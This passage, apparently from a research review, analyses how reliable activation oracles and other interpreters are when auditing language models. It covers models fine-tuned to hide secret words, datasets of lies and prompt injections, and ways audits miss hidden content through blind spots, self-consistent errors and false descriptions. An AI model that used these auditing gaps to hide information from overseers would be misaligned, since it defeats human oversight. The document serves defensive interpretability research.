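The layout of a conversation is a good guide to which tokens to describe when an auditor can generate only a few descriptions. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple model to rank tokens by speaker and position in the conversation. In 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, it predicted which descriptions would be relevant better than the best of thirteen measures of the target model's computation. An audit of a conversation counts as successful if at least one description is relevant. The table shows the success rate from describing the top 5% of tokens as a share of the success rate from describing all of them.

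| Dataset | Top 5% of tokens | Random 5% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% |

On a third dataset, of honest and lying replies, the top 5% reached only 81.3%. Requiring three relevant descriptions instead of one lowered the first two figures to 78.5% and 56.8%. The ranking model was also trained on labelled conversations of the same kind, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have.

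The first token of a conversation is a particularly poor place to take an activation from. At that token and at some punctuation marks, language models produce very large values in a few coordinates, almost regardless of the text. For five of the models and datasets, the best single measure of computation always ranked such a token first, and the token's description was never relevant. A G study that used only these tokens would probably give a low coefficient, because the descriptions would hardly differ between conversations.

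### The code that collects the activations

Even with the source token and layer fixed, the activation can depend on the software used to compute it. Different implementations of attention should compute the same function up to rounding. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* reports that on Qwen3.6-27B, activations from FlashAttention 4 had a *cosine similarity* of only .87 to .97 with those from FlashAttention 2, while two other implementations matched FlashAttention 2 to above .9999. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When two vectors are scaled to the same length, as they are in an oracle, a similarity of .87 means that the difference between them is about half as long as either vector.

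An auditor could easily miss this error. It appeared only in runs that collect activations, while the text the model generated with FlashAttention 4 matched the reference. On Qwen3-8B, all four implementations agreed up to rounding, so a check on the smaller model would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers also found that the original code for collecting activations from several layers selected a window of tokens that was off by one position, which could matter when the information sits at a single token.

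Repeating the description with new seeds or templates can't reveal errors in how the activation was collected, because every repetition starts from the same faulty activation. A direct check is to collect a few activations with a second implementation and compare the vectors before describing them.

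## What does repeated sampling reveal, and what does it hide?

An auditor can fix the template, source position and insertion position, run the same interpreter twice, and still get two different descriptions. The runs differ only in the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws. (Two oracles trained from different seeds are different interpreters.) Repeated sampling is the easiest reliability check because it only requires running the interpreter again with a new seed, but the results are easy to overinterpret.

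### Temperature and greedy decoding

At each step, the interpreter assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every possible next token $x$. The *temperature* $T$ reshapes these probabilities before the draw:

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose an oracle answers with a single token and the secret word is "moon". With invented probabilities for $T = 1$, the formula gives:

| Temperature | "secret" | "moon" | "password" |
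|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .78 | .20 | .02 |
| 1 | .60 | .30 | .10 |
| 2 | .47 | .33 | .19 |

A low temperature $T$ concentrates the draws on the most probable token, and a high one spreads them across more tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches one, and this limit is called *greedy decoding*.

Greedy decoding removes the variance between seeds but not the error. At a temperature of 1, this oracle outputs "moon" in 30% of draws. With greedy decoding, it outputs "secret" every time, so the auditor can't tell that "moon" had a probability of .30. Kishore likewise notes that when language models are used as raters, a low temperature makes repeated runs more consistent but does not reduce the variance between prompts or models.

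Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample every NLA description at a temperature of 1, so any description they show is one of many possible samples. In one experiment, they edited descriptions to change the target model's behavior and averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions of the same activation, which reduces the effect of any single sample.

### Why seeds are nested

A seed has no general tendency to raise or lower scores, even when a researcher reuses it with every template and every activation, as in a crossed design. The same random number picks unrelated tokens when the probabilities differ, and once two runs differ in one token, they usually diverge further. Each draw therefore belongs only to its own combination of activation, template, insertion position and interpreter, and all of the seed variance is part of the residual.

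Separating seed variance from the interaction of all the other conditions takes at least two draws per combination. For yes-or-no scores, if descriptions from one combination name "moon" with probability $\pi$, a single draw has a variance of $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is .21 when $\pi$ is .3 and zero when $\pi$ is 0 or 1. Forced choice has no seed variance because it involves no draws.

### Twenty answers to the same question

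In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, the secret-word study, the researchers tested whether agreement between seeds indicates that an answer is right. Their measure of confidence is the share of the twenty answers that match the most common one:

$$c = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$th answer, $\hat a$ is the most common one, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

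They judged the confidence scores in two ways. The *expected calibration error* tests whether a confidence can serve as a probability, so that answers with a confidence of .8 are right 80% of the time. It sorts the $N$ answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\rvert.$$

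Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a mean confidence of .9 and an accuracy of .5, and the other 40 have a mean confidence and an accuracy of .3. The calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0 = .24$.

The other measure is AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The two measures can disagree. If an oracle is right 22% of the time and every answer gets a confidence of .22, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is .5, so the confidence doesn't help pick out the right answers.

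The table compares agreement at a temperature of 1 with two alternatives that need no sampling. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Oracle | Agreement among 20 answers | Probability of the greedy answer | Confidence the oracle writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .057 / .829 | .255 / .840 | .582 / .516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | .147 / .851 | .131 / .835 | .753 / .404 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .177 / .724 | .037 / .666 | .783 / .500 |
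| Gemma-3-27B | .134 / .887 | .151 / .905 | .562 / .531 |

Agreement separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on all four oracles. The study includes only twenty secret words, so the researchers redrew the set of words at random 1,000 times. Agreement had a higher AUROC than written confidence every time.

### Asking the oracle how sure it is

To measure written confidence, the researchers asked "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" after each greedy answer, with the activations still inserted. The replies did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on essentially every sample, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers attribute this to chat models' tendency to express high confidence whether or not they are right.

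The oracle's probabilities are more informative than the number it writes. In another test, the researchers computed the probabilities of five fixed replies, from "very low" to "very high". "Very high" was the most probable reply on nearly every sample, but its probability still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of .64 on Gemma-2-9B and .78 to .81 on the other models. Calibration was inconsistent across models, with an error of .069 on Qwen3.6-27B and .425 on Qwen3-8B.

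The probability of the greedy answer takes one generation instead of twenty. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$c = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the answer word and $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. Its AUROC is close to that of agreement on three of the four oracles. On Qwen3-8B it is much too low as a probability, probably because an oracle can express one answer in several ways, such as "moon", "Moon" or "It is the moon", and the product covers only one of them. Counting draws adds these versions together.

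With labelled examples, a researcher can correct such a bias by fitting a curve that converts raw confidence into a probability. A two-parameter curve fitted on half of the Qwen3-8B samples reduced the calibration error on the other half from .258 to .018, but both halves contained samples for the same twenty words. When the researchers fitted the curve on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from .172 to .128, and on Gemma-2-9B it rose from .072 to .101. The second test is closer to a real audit, where the secret is new.

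An auditor who can list the possible answers should use forced choice instead of repeated sampling. The probability of the chosen word has an AUROC of .92 to .96, higher than that of any free-text method, and getting it takes no repeated draws.

### How temperature changes agreement

The amount of agreement depends heavily on the temperature, and so does its calibration error:

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
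|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | .334 | .479 | .613 | .453 |
| 0.5 | .193 | .327 | .480 | .362 |
| 0.7 | .097 | .218 | .338 | .260 |
| 1.0 | .057 | .147 | .177 | .134 |
| 1.3 | .076 | .125 | .079 | .117 |
| 1.5 | .083 | .103 | .054 | .131 |
| 1.75 | not run | .097 | .040 | not run |
| 2.0 | not run | .077 | .050 | not run |

Gemma-2-9B shows the largest change. Its accuracy barely changes with temperature, from 22% at 0.3 to 20% at 1.75. At 0.3 its calibration error is .613, which means that the most common answer made up about 83% of the draws on average if the oracle was overconfident throughout. At 1.75 the average share must be between 16% and 24%, because the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The activations and questions are the same at both temperatures, so an agreement of 83% means little unless the report also gives the temperature.

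Higher temperatures can lower accuracy, which fell on Qwen3.6-27B from 23% at 0.3 to 17% at 2.0. With too little randomness, answers become so uniform that agreement carries little information. This happened with *power sampling*, which favours answers that are probable as a whole instead of token by token. At its sharpest setting, nearly all runs ended on the greedy answer, right or wrong, and the AUROC of agreement was .55 to .67, compared with .65 to .86 at the mildest setting.

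The researchers choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few secret words with known answers. With five such words, the calibration error on the remaining words was .124 for Gemma-3-27B, where the best possible temperature gives .117, and .075 for Qwen3-8B, where the best gives .057.

When no labelled words are available, the paper recommends a temperature of 1, because its largest calibration error across the four oracles (.177) is smaller than that of the other free-text methods. A temperature of 1.3 would have been better by the same criterion, with a largest error of .125, but finding this out required labels, and it may not hold for other oracles.

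### How many draws are enough

The researchers also calculated agreement from only the first few of the twenty answers. The cells again give the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Oracle and temperature | 3 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 1.0 | .240 / .808 | .131 / .823 | .069 / .835 | .057 / .829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1.5 | .313 / .735 | .204 / .766 | .131 / .797 | .103 / .812 |
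| Gemma-2-9B, 1.5 | .307 / .698 | .198 / .745 | .101 / .739 | .054 / .748 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 1.3 | .223 / .814 | .110 / .824 | .097 / .853 | .117 / .876 |

Most of the improvement comes within the first ten answers, and on Gemma-3-27B the calibration error rises slightly after that. Small samples exaggerate agreement because the most common of three answers has a share of at least one third, even if it would make up only a tenth of a much larger sample.

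Even twenty draws give only a rough estimate for a single activation. If an answer's true share is .5, the standard error is about .11 with twenty draws and .16 with ten, so the auditor can't tell a true share of .5 from one of .6.

Repeated sampling can also miss information. On 44% to 64% of samples, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty answers drawn at a temperature of 1 named the secret word. Forced choice still found the word in 23% to 30% of these cases. A word with a probability of .01 per draw is missing from all twenty draws 82% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence that the oracle extracted nothing about it.

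### Keeping only the answers that agree

Bauer and colleagues sample an oracle's answer several times and keep it only if enough of the samples match. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. When they required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of those were right.

In a set of 1,000 items, the filter would keep 194 answers, of which about 183 are right. It would discard roughly 283 right answers along with 523 wrong ones. That is a good tradeoff for an auditor who wants a short list of claims to follow up. But about a third of the discarded answers are right, so she shouldn't treat a claim's failure to pass the filter as evidence against it.

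The 80% threshold is specific to the oracle and the temperature. On Gemma-2-9B at a temperature of 0.3, where average agreement was about 83% and accuracy was 22%, the same threshold would probably keep more wrong answers than right ones.

The filter also needs short answers that a program can compare. An NLA description can run to about 500 tokens, and two draws will almost never match word for word. The researcher first has to extract claims or score the descriptions, and the scorer's errors then affect the measured agreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Each token's description comes from a new draw and a different activation, so this method can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the source position.

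### What counts as signal when only the seed changes

Suppose the researcher describes many activations with one template, one insertion position and one interpreter, and draws two descriptions of each. Let $p$ stand for activations, $q$ for templates, $j$ for insertion positions, $m$ for interpreters and $r$ for seeds. If all facets except seeds are crossed, the two scores of one activation share its universe-score effect and all of its interactions with the chosen conditions. The variance of those interactions is

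$$I = \sigma^2_{pq}+\sigma^2_{pj}+\sigma^2_{pm}+\sigma^2_{pqj}+\sigma^2_{pqm}+\sigma^2_{pjm}+\sigma^2_{pqjm}.$$

Only the seed effect, with variance $\sigma^2_r$, differs between the two draws. The expected reliability over seeds is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{seed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_p+I}{\sigma^2_p+I+\sigma^2_r}.$$

If other templates, insertion positions and interpreters would have been equally acceptable, $I$ is error, and the coefficient for a single description is

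$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+I+\sigma^2_r} = \rho_{\text{seed}}\times\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+I}.$$

More draws shrink $\sigma^2_r$ and push $\rho_{\text{seed}}$ towards 1, but they don't change the last fraction, so $E\rho^2$ can never exceed it. This is the gap between .93 and .74 in Kishore's simulated ratings. In the extreme case, an oracle assigns each activation an arbitrary word that depends on the wording of the question but not on the seed. If no part of the scores stays the same across wordings, $\sigma^2_p$ is zero, so $\rho_{\text{seed}}$ can be close to 1 while $E\rho^2$ is zero.

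The share of the most common answer is an even less demanding test, because it involves only one activation at a time. An oracle asked for "the secret word" may write "secret" because the question contains it, and new seeds will tend to reproduce that error as long as the question stays the same. Agreement between samples predicts correctness on the secret-word task because wrong answers there are usually less stable than right ones, which may not be true of other tasks. The oracle that answered "10" or "12" to almost every arithmetic problem would have shown high agreement on wrong answers.

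Ordinary language models make such errors too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked several models trivia and science questions and drew fifteen answers to each at a temperature of 0.5, plus the greedy answer. They called an error *self-consistent* if all sixteen answers had the same meaning. They tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread across different meanings. It separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of .82 to .92, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only .36 to .54, where guessing would give .5.

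This failure is partly true by definition, since a method that looks for disagreement between samples can't detect errors that were selected because the samples agreed. The more informative result is that, on the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Improving the interpreter may therefore reduce unstable descriptions without reducing stable false ones, although nobody appears to have tested this for descriptions of activations.

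Tan and colleagues also found that these errors are mostly specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing answers with a second model would therefore have exposed many errors that running more seeds could not.

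## Do different interpreter models give the same description?

A second interpreter can reveal mistakes that the first one repeats when it is rerun with new seeds. But few target models have more than one interpreter, and the available ones are often closely related.

### Which interpreters are interchangeable

An interpreter is *admissible* if the auditor would accept its description of an activation in place of another interpreter's. It must first be able to use the activation vector, whose numbers have meaning only within the model that produced them. The 500th number in a Llama activation is unrelated to the 500th number in a Qwen activation, and the two vectors may differ in length.

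Most researchers avoid this problem by turning a copy of the target model into the interpreter. In the secret-word study by Torrielli and colleagues, the oracle and the target are the same chat model, each with its own small set of added weights. To be included, an interpreter should also pass a test on activations whose content is known, because a model that can't interpret the target's activations adds only noise.

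Interpreters that meet both conditions can still differ in several ways:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Model family | A Qwen model and a Llama model both describe Llama activations |
| Size | The interpreters have 4 billion and 14 billion parameters |
| Training data | One interpreter learned from the original model's activations, the other from a fine-tuned copy's |
| Starting point | Two NLAs had different example descriptions in their warm start |
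| Training seed | Researchers ran the same training recipe twice |

Two interpreters that differ only in their training seed share any errors that come from their model family, training data or starting point. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a description is reliable, as is agreement between two nearly identical templates. A study has to report whether its interpreters differ in seed, family, data or starting point.

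### Twenty words and four oracles

Torrielli and colleagues published the accuracy of each of their four oracles on each of the twenty secret words. They did not run a variance analysis, but their table has the right form for one, with words as the objects and oracles as the facet. Each entry is the share of 300 samples in which the most common of twenty answers was right. These are three of the twenty rows, with the averages:

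| Word | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | .827 | .380 | .623 | .467 | .574 |
| rock | .120 | .170 | .087 | .587 | .241 |
| song | .150 | .100 | .000 | .047 | .074 |
| All twenty words | .402 | .225 | .219 | .429 | .319 |

A word can be hard for one oracle and easy for another. The oracles for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B have similar average accuracies, but "rock" is the hardest of the twenty words for the Qwen3-8B oracle, with an accuracy of .12, and the second easiest for the Gemma-3-27B oracle, at .59.

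The analysis starts from three *mean squares*, which measure how much the word averages vary, how much the oracle averages vary, and how much variation remains after subtracting both. Each is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (19, 3 and 57):

$$MS_w = .0674, \qquad MS_o = .2536, \qquad MS_{wo} = .0193.$$

Even if all words were equally easy on average, the word averages would differ somewhat because each includes four interactions. The estimates of the variance components correct for this:

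$$\sigma^2_w = \frac{MS_w - MS_{wo}}{4} = .0120, \qquad \sigma^2_o = \frac{MS_o - MS_{wo}}{20} = .0117, \qquad \sigma^2_{wo} = MS_{wo} = .0193.$$

| Source | What it reflects | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Some words are easier on every oracle | .0120 | 28% |
| Oracles | Some oracles are more accurate on every word | .0117 | 27% |
| Word × oracle and remainder | Different words are easy on different oracles | .0193 | 45% |

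Most of the last component, .0193, probably comes from real differences between the pairings of oracle and target. If the 300 samples behind each entry were independent, random sampling noise would contribute only about .0006. The true figure may be higher because the samples share a target model and a set of prompts.

With a single oracle,

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{.0120}{.0120 + .0193} \approx .38, \qquad \Phi = \frac{.0120}{.0120 + .0117 + .0193} \approx .28.$$

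Averaging over four oracles raises these coefficients to .71 and .61. Reaching .8 would take 7 oracles for $E\rho^2$ and 11 for $\Phi$.

The figure of 11 is rough because four oracles are too few to estimate how much oracles vary. An approximate 95% interval for the oracle component runs from .003 to .18. Even with the other two components held at their estimates, the number of oracles needed could be anywhere from 8 to 65.

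The correlations between pairs of oracles average .38, as the coefficient implies. The accuracies for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B correlate at .73 across the twenty words, while the other five pairs range from .24 to .36. The two Qwen oracles correlate at only .36 and the two Gemma oracles at .25, so sharing a model family doesn't seem to make the same words easy for both oracles. With twenty words, though, a correlation of .25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.2 to .6.

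This analysis is seriously limited because the target model and layer change along with the oracle. "Rock" may be easy on Gemma-3-27B because the oracle is good at that word, because the target model represents it more clearly, or because the fine-tuning that hid the word worked differently. The oracle component and the interaction include all of these effects, so both overstate the disagreement between the oracles themselves if the target models cause some of the variance.

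The scores also measure only how readable a word is, so two oracles could get the same score on "rock" and still give different wrong answers. Measuring agreement on content requires running several interpreters on the same activations.

Torrielli and colleagues point out that all four oracles were also trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe. Oracles trained in other ways might vary more.

### Interpreters from another model family

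Using an interpreter from another family would separate the interpreter from the target, but the first attempt at this mostly failed. Li and colleagues trained Ministral-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, to answer questions about activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They used Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data and the same six tests of related facts as in their experiments with paraphrases. The table compares it with a Llama interpreter for the same layer-15 activations:

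| Fact to name | Llama interpreter | Ministral interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | .78 | .00 |
| A dish's country | .30 | .08 |
| An athlete's position | .68 | .05 |
| An athlete's sport | .83 | .20 |
| A product's company | .66 | .05 |
| A star's constellation | .42 | .08 |

(The paper sets the Ministral results beside a Llama average over layers 1 to 15, which gives .79 for currencies.)

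A Ministral interpreter trained on Ministral's own activations named the right currency 77% of the time, averaged over the same range of layers, so Ministral isn't a poor interpreter in general. The problem must come from going from one model's vectors to the other's. In G study terms, the Ministral interpreter isn't admissible for Llama, and including it would make descriptions look less reliable than they are.

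*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results with an explicit translation step. A small network, the *adapter*, turns one activation into several vectors that take the place of word embeddings at the start of the interpreter's prompt. Training has two stages:

1. The interpreter stays frozen while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the interpreter can reconstruct the source text up to the activation's token.
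2. The adapter and a small set of added weights in the interpreter learn together from about 950,000 question–answer pairs.

The source texts are at most 64 tokens long, and the interpreter never receives them. The researchers score answers with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. Identical texts score 1, while the untrained methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, scored below zero. These are the results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

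| Interpreter | Training recipe | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter, both stages | .379 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adapter, both stages | .369 |
| Qwen3-4B | New adapter only, other weights reused from training on Qwen activations | .346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LatentQA | .370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation oracle | .362 |

A smaller model from another family therefore did about as well as a copy of the target model. Interpreter size made a moderate difference. With the same Llama activations, Qwen interpreters with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored .323, .369, .368 and .388.

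The training recipe sometimes mattered more than the model family. For activations from Qwen3-4B, three interpreters built on that model scored .344 with the adapter, .327 with LatentQA and .234 with the activation oracle recipe. For Llama, the scores for the same three recipes were within .017 of each other, so the effect of a recipe depends on the target.

It is unclear why this approach worked when the Ministral interpreter failed. Removing the first training stage made results worse, so the translation step helps. But the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, whereas Li and colleagues tested on unfamiliar tasks and required the exact answer.

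These scores also don't show that two interpreters agree about anything beyond the text. The first stage trains the adapter to recover the source text, which contains the answers to the test questions, so an interpreter can do well just by recovering that text. Some agreement may not depend on the activation at all. When the researchers removed the adapter's output but kept the interpreter's added weights, the interpreter still did much better than an untrained model on questions about topic or tone. Two interpreters trained on the same questions could agree on such answers because they learned the same tendencies. The interpreter without activations was much weaker on questions about specific facts, so agreement on those questions is better evidence that both interpreters are using the activation.

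The method is useful for a reliability study mainly because it allows a crossed design, in which several interpreters describe the same activations from several targets. Researchers could then estimate separately how much the interpreters and the targets contribute to differences in the descriptions. One Qwen3-4B model, with a separately trained adapter for each target, described activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models with BERTScores between .354 and .377. Meng and colleagues did something similar within one model family, using adapters to pass feature directions from Gemma models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters to their 27-billion-parameter interpreter.

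### Blind spots from the training activations

Auditors often want to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model that already has an interpreter. In their study of 4.7 million NLA descriptions, Torrielli and colleagues applied the existing interpreter unchanged because, they note, training a new one for each copy would cost more than the audit itself. One might expect an interpreter trained on the fine-tuned copy to do better, because it has practiced on that copy's activations.

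Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained a separate activation oracle on the activations of each copy. The oracles had the same starting model, questions and training settings. Only the model that supplied the training activations was different. The table shows how often an oracle named the hidden word from activations recorded while the target model was giving a hint:

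| Hidden word | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on the other four words' models (range) | Oracle trained on this word's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 94% | 78% (65–92%) | 45% |
| flag | 96% | 83% (78–86%) | 47% |
| leaf | 90% | 49% (31–67%) | 14% |
| moon | 94% | 82% (77–89%) | 46% |
| wave | 95% | 61% (51–66%) | 22% |
| Average | 94% | 71% | 35% |

For every word, the oracle trained on that word's own model did worst. If all five fine-tuned oracles were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 3,125 times. The other four oracles' results also differ, by up to 36 percentage points on "leaf", although they receive the same activations.

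The clearest case of disagreement is a target model that hides both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. An auditor with only one of these oracles could conclude that the target model has a single secret, and repeating the test with new seeds would tend to support that conclusion.

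The information does reach the oracle, since a probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 could still detect the hidden word well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23, the word's probability recovered more than when they removed them from any other range of layers. The fine-tuned oracle therefore seems to have learned not to output the word. It plausibly learned to disregard the trace of the word because the trace was present throughout training but never helped it answer a question.

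The size of the effect depends heavily on how the target model was trained. The figures above are for targets fine-tuned only on the guessing game. When half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, the three averages were 78%, 73% and 66%, so the blind spot nearly disappeared. When those same targets wrote a prescribed, uninformative text instead of a hint, the averages were 84%, 33% and 15%, so the blind spot was large again. These last results also show that training an oracle on any fine-tuned model can make it worse in general.

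For targets trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did poorly and the differences between them were small. The study covers one base model and five words, so it isn't known how common such blind spots are in other settings.

Given these results, an oracle trained on the audited model may pass every test on known texts and still miss whatever is always present in that model. A safer choice of interpreter is an oracle trained on the original model, or several oracles trained on different models. If one oracle's description includes a secret and another's does not, the auditor shouldn't simply average the two answers, because the disagreement suggests a blind spot.

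### Repeating the training

Two training runs produce different interpreters even with identical data. The random seed typically affects the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which descriptions the model samples and learns from.

Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs with different seeds for each of their main recipes, and they report the range of results as well as the mean. On the test with fabricated facts, results varied so much between seeds that the researchers stopped using it to compare recipes. They sampled 48 descriptions for each episode, so chance in the wording of single descriptions is unlikely to explain the differences. This is worrying because the test resembles a real audit more than most tests do, and two NLAs from the same recipe could lead to different conclusions about whether a model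 knew it was inventing something.

Three seeds are enough to reveal a problem like this but not to measure it precisely. If results across training runs are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. Bazzani and Mossing computed their intervals for differences between recipes by resampling the test items while keeping the three seeds fixed. These intervals therefore describe these particular NLAs, and a fourth training run could fall outside them more often than the nominal 5%.

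Some summary measures are much more stable. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports that the loss on held-out answers averaged 1.8428 across five runs of the second training stage, with a standard deviation of .0012. But this loss is an average over many questions, so it could stay the same while the answers about particular activations change. Researchers need the descriptions from each run to estimate the interaction between training seed and activation, and neither study reports this interaction.

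The length of training also affects what an NLA's descriptions reveal. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs throughout 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. All scores rose in the first 100 iterations. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at revealing the historical period of a book and the technique behind a mathematical answer. The reconstruction reward improved throughout. Because the same NLA can reveal different information after 100 iterations than after 500, a study should name the checkpoint it used.

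### Starting from false descriptions

Claude writes the descriptions for an NLA's warm start by guessing what the target model might be representing. Researchers tested how much these guesses matter by changing them while keeping the rest of the training the same. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the target and about a fifth of the usual number of training documents.

In the first experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every example. After the warm start, the NLA reliably repeated it in its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 iterations, probably because a fixed sentence uses up space without helping the reconstructor.

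In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of each description. This was almost as easy to remove. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and in 0.6% after 200.

In the third and more damaging experiment, the researchers told Claude to make only false statements about the source text, though it still usually quoted the final word correctly. They then compared the resulting NLA with one trained from ordinary guesses. A judge model split descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim as plausible if it was true of the text, with partial credit.

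| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | .61 | .33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | .70 | .68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at rebuilding activations, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the second NLA's claims only slightly more truthful and made the ordinary NLA's claims less truthful.

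One explanation is that a few correct details carry most of the information. In a separate test, an NLA trained only on the part of each description that concerns the final token reached .67. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns to decode them. If descriptions of texts about dogs always said the text was about baking, the reconstructor could learn to treat "baking" as a sign of dogs.

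The experiment used one small model, and the effect might be weaker with more data or a larger model. Still, it shows that the fraction of variance explained can't be the only test of whether two NLAs are interchangeable. An auditor who compared these two by that number would consider them nearly equivalent, even though one makes plausible claims about eleven times as often. A better entry test, run before the G study, would also check each NLA's claims about known texts and exclude any NLA that fails.

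Training seeds can also agree because they share a bias from their starting examples. Bazzani and Mossing warm-started their NLAs with examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those examples have a systematic bias that survives reinforcement learning, all the seeds can inherit it. Detecting it would require warm-starting NLAs with examples from several writers, with more than one training run per writer to separate the effect of the writer from that of the seed.

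## Which facet matters most, and how would a full study find out?

No published study appears to have varied the template, the insertion position, the seed and the interpreter on the same activations and measured how much of the variance each one accounts for. Nobody can yet say which of the four matters most. Similar studies of other measurements suggest what to expect and how to run such a study here.

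### Why the existing results can't be ranked

The results for single facets look comparable because many of them are success rates. The oracle was right on 2, 7 and 11 of 16 replies to Jo's three questions about the car wash, so the success rates have a variance of .079. The variance component for differences between oracles in the secret-word study was .0117. By these figures, the wording of the question matters almost seven times as much as the choice of oracle.

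That conclusion would be wrong for several reasons. Jo's figure covers sixteen replies to a single question and is partly due to chance, while the other figure is based on twenty words with 300 samples each. One of Jo's questions isn't a paraphrase of the others, and without it the variance falls to .049. The figure for oracles includes differences between their target models. Both figures also describe average success, whereas disagreement about particular activations lowers $E\rho^2$.

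Even two facets in the same experiment can be hard to compare. Before rewording the question, Jo tried supplying the activations from one token, from five tokens with a majority vote, and from a whole segment at once. The oracle was right on 3, 3 and 2 of 16 replies. Rewording the question then raised the number to 11. These results don't show that the choice of tokens is unimportant, because Jo compared the three ways using only the question that worked worst, which left little room for any of them to do better. The choice might matter a lot with a better question, and only a crossed design would show it.

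### The nearest existing study

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. It studies descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. One language model describes a feature from example texts that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the description's score. The researchers varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the describing model, and the wording of the finished description.

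For each source of variation, they report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. The table gives it for two scoring rules. In simulation, the second model predicts how active the feature is at each token, and in detection it predicts which texts activate the feature. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

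| What varied | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of example texts | −.02 / −.05 | .18 / .07 |
| Collection of texts | .03 / .16 | .15 / .41 |
| Describing model | .57 / .44 | .75 / .85 |
| Wording of the finished description | .86 / .93 | .82 / .93 |

The choice of describing model clearly matters, but the choice of examples matters much more. This ranking depends on the scoring rule. Under a third rule, called fuzzing, none of the four sources had a correlation above .35, and rewording the description was about as harmful as changing the describing model.

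These results don't transfer directly to activations. A feature's description summarises many texts, while an activation comes from one token, so describing an activation involves no sampling of examples. The paraphrases reworded the answer instead of the question, and the study used only two describing models. The design was also only partly crossed, so van der Ben and colleagues call their variance estimates approximate.

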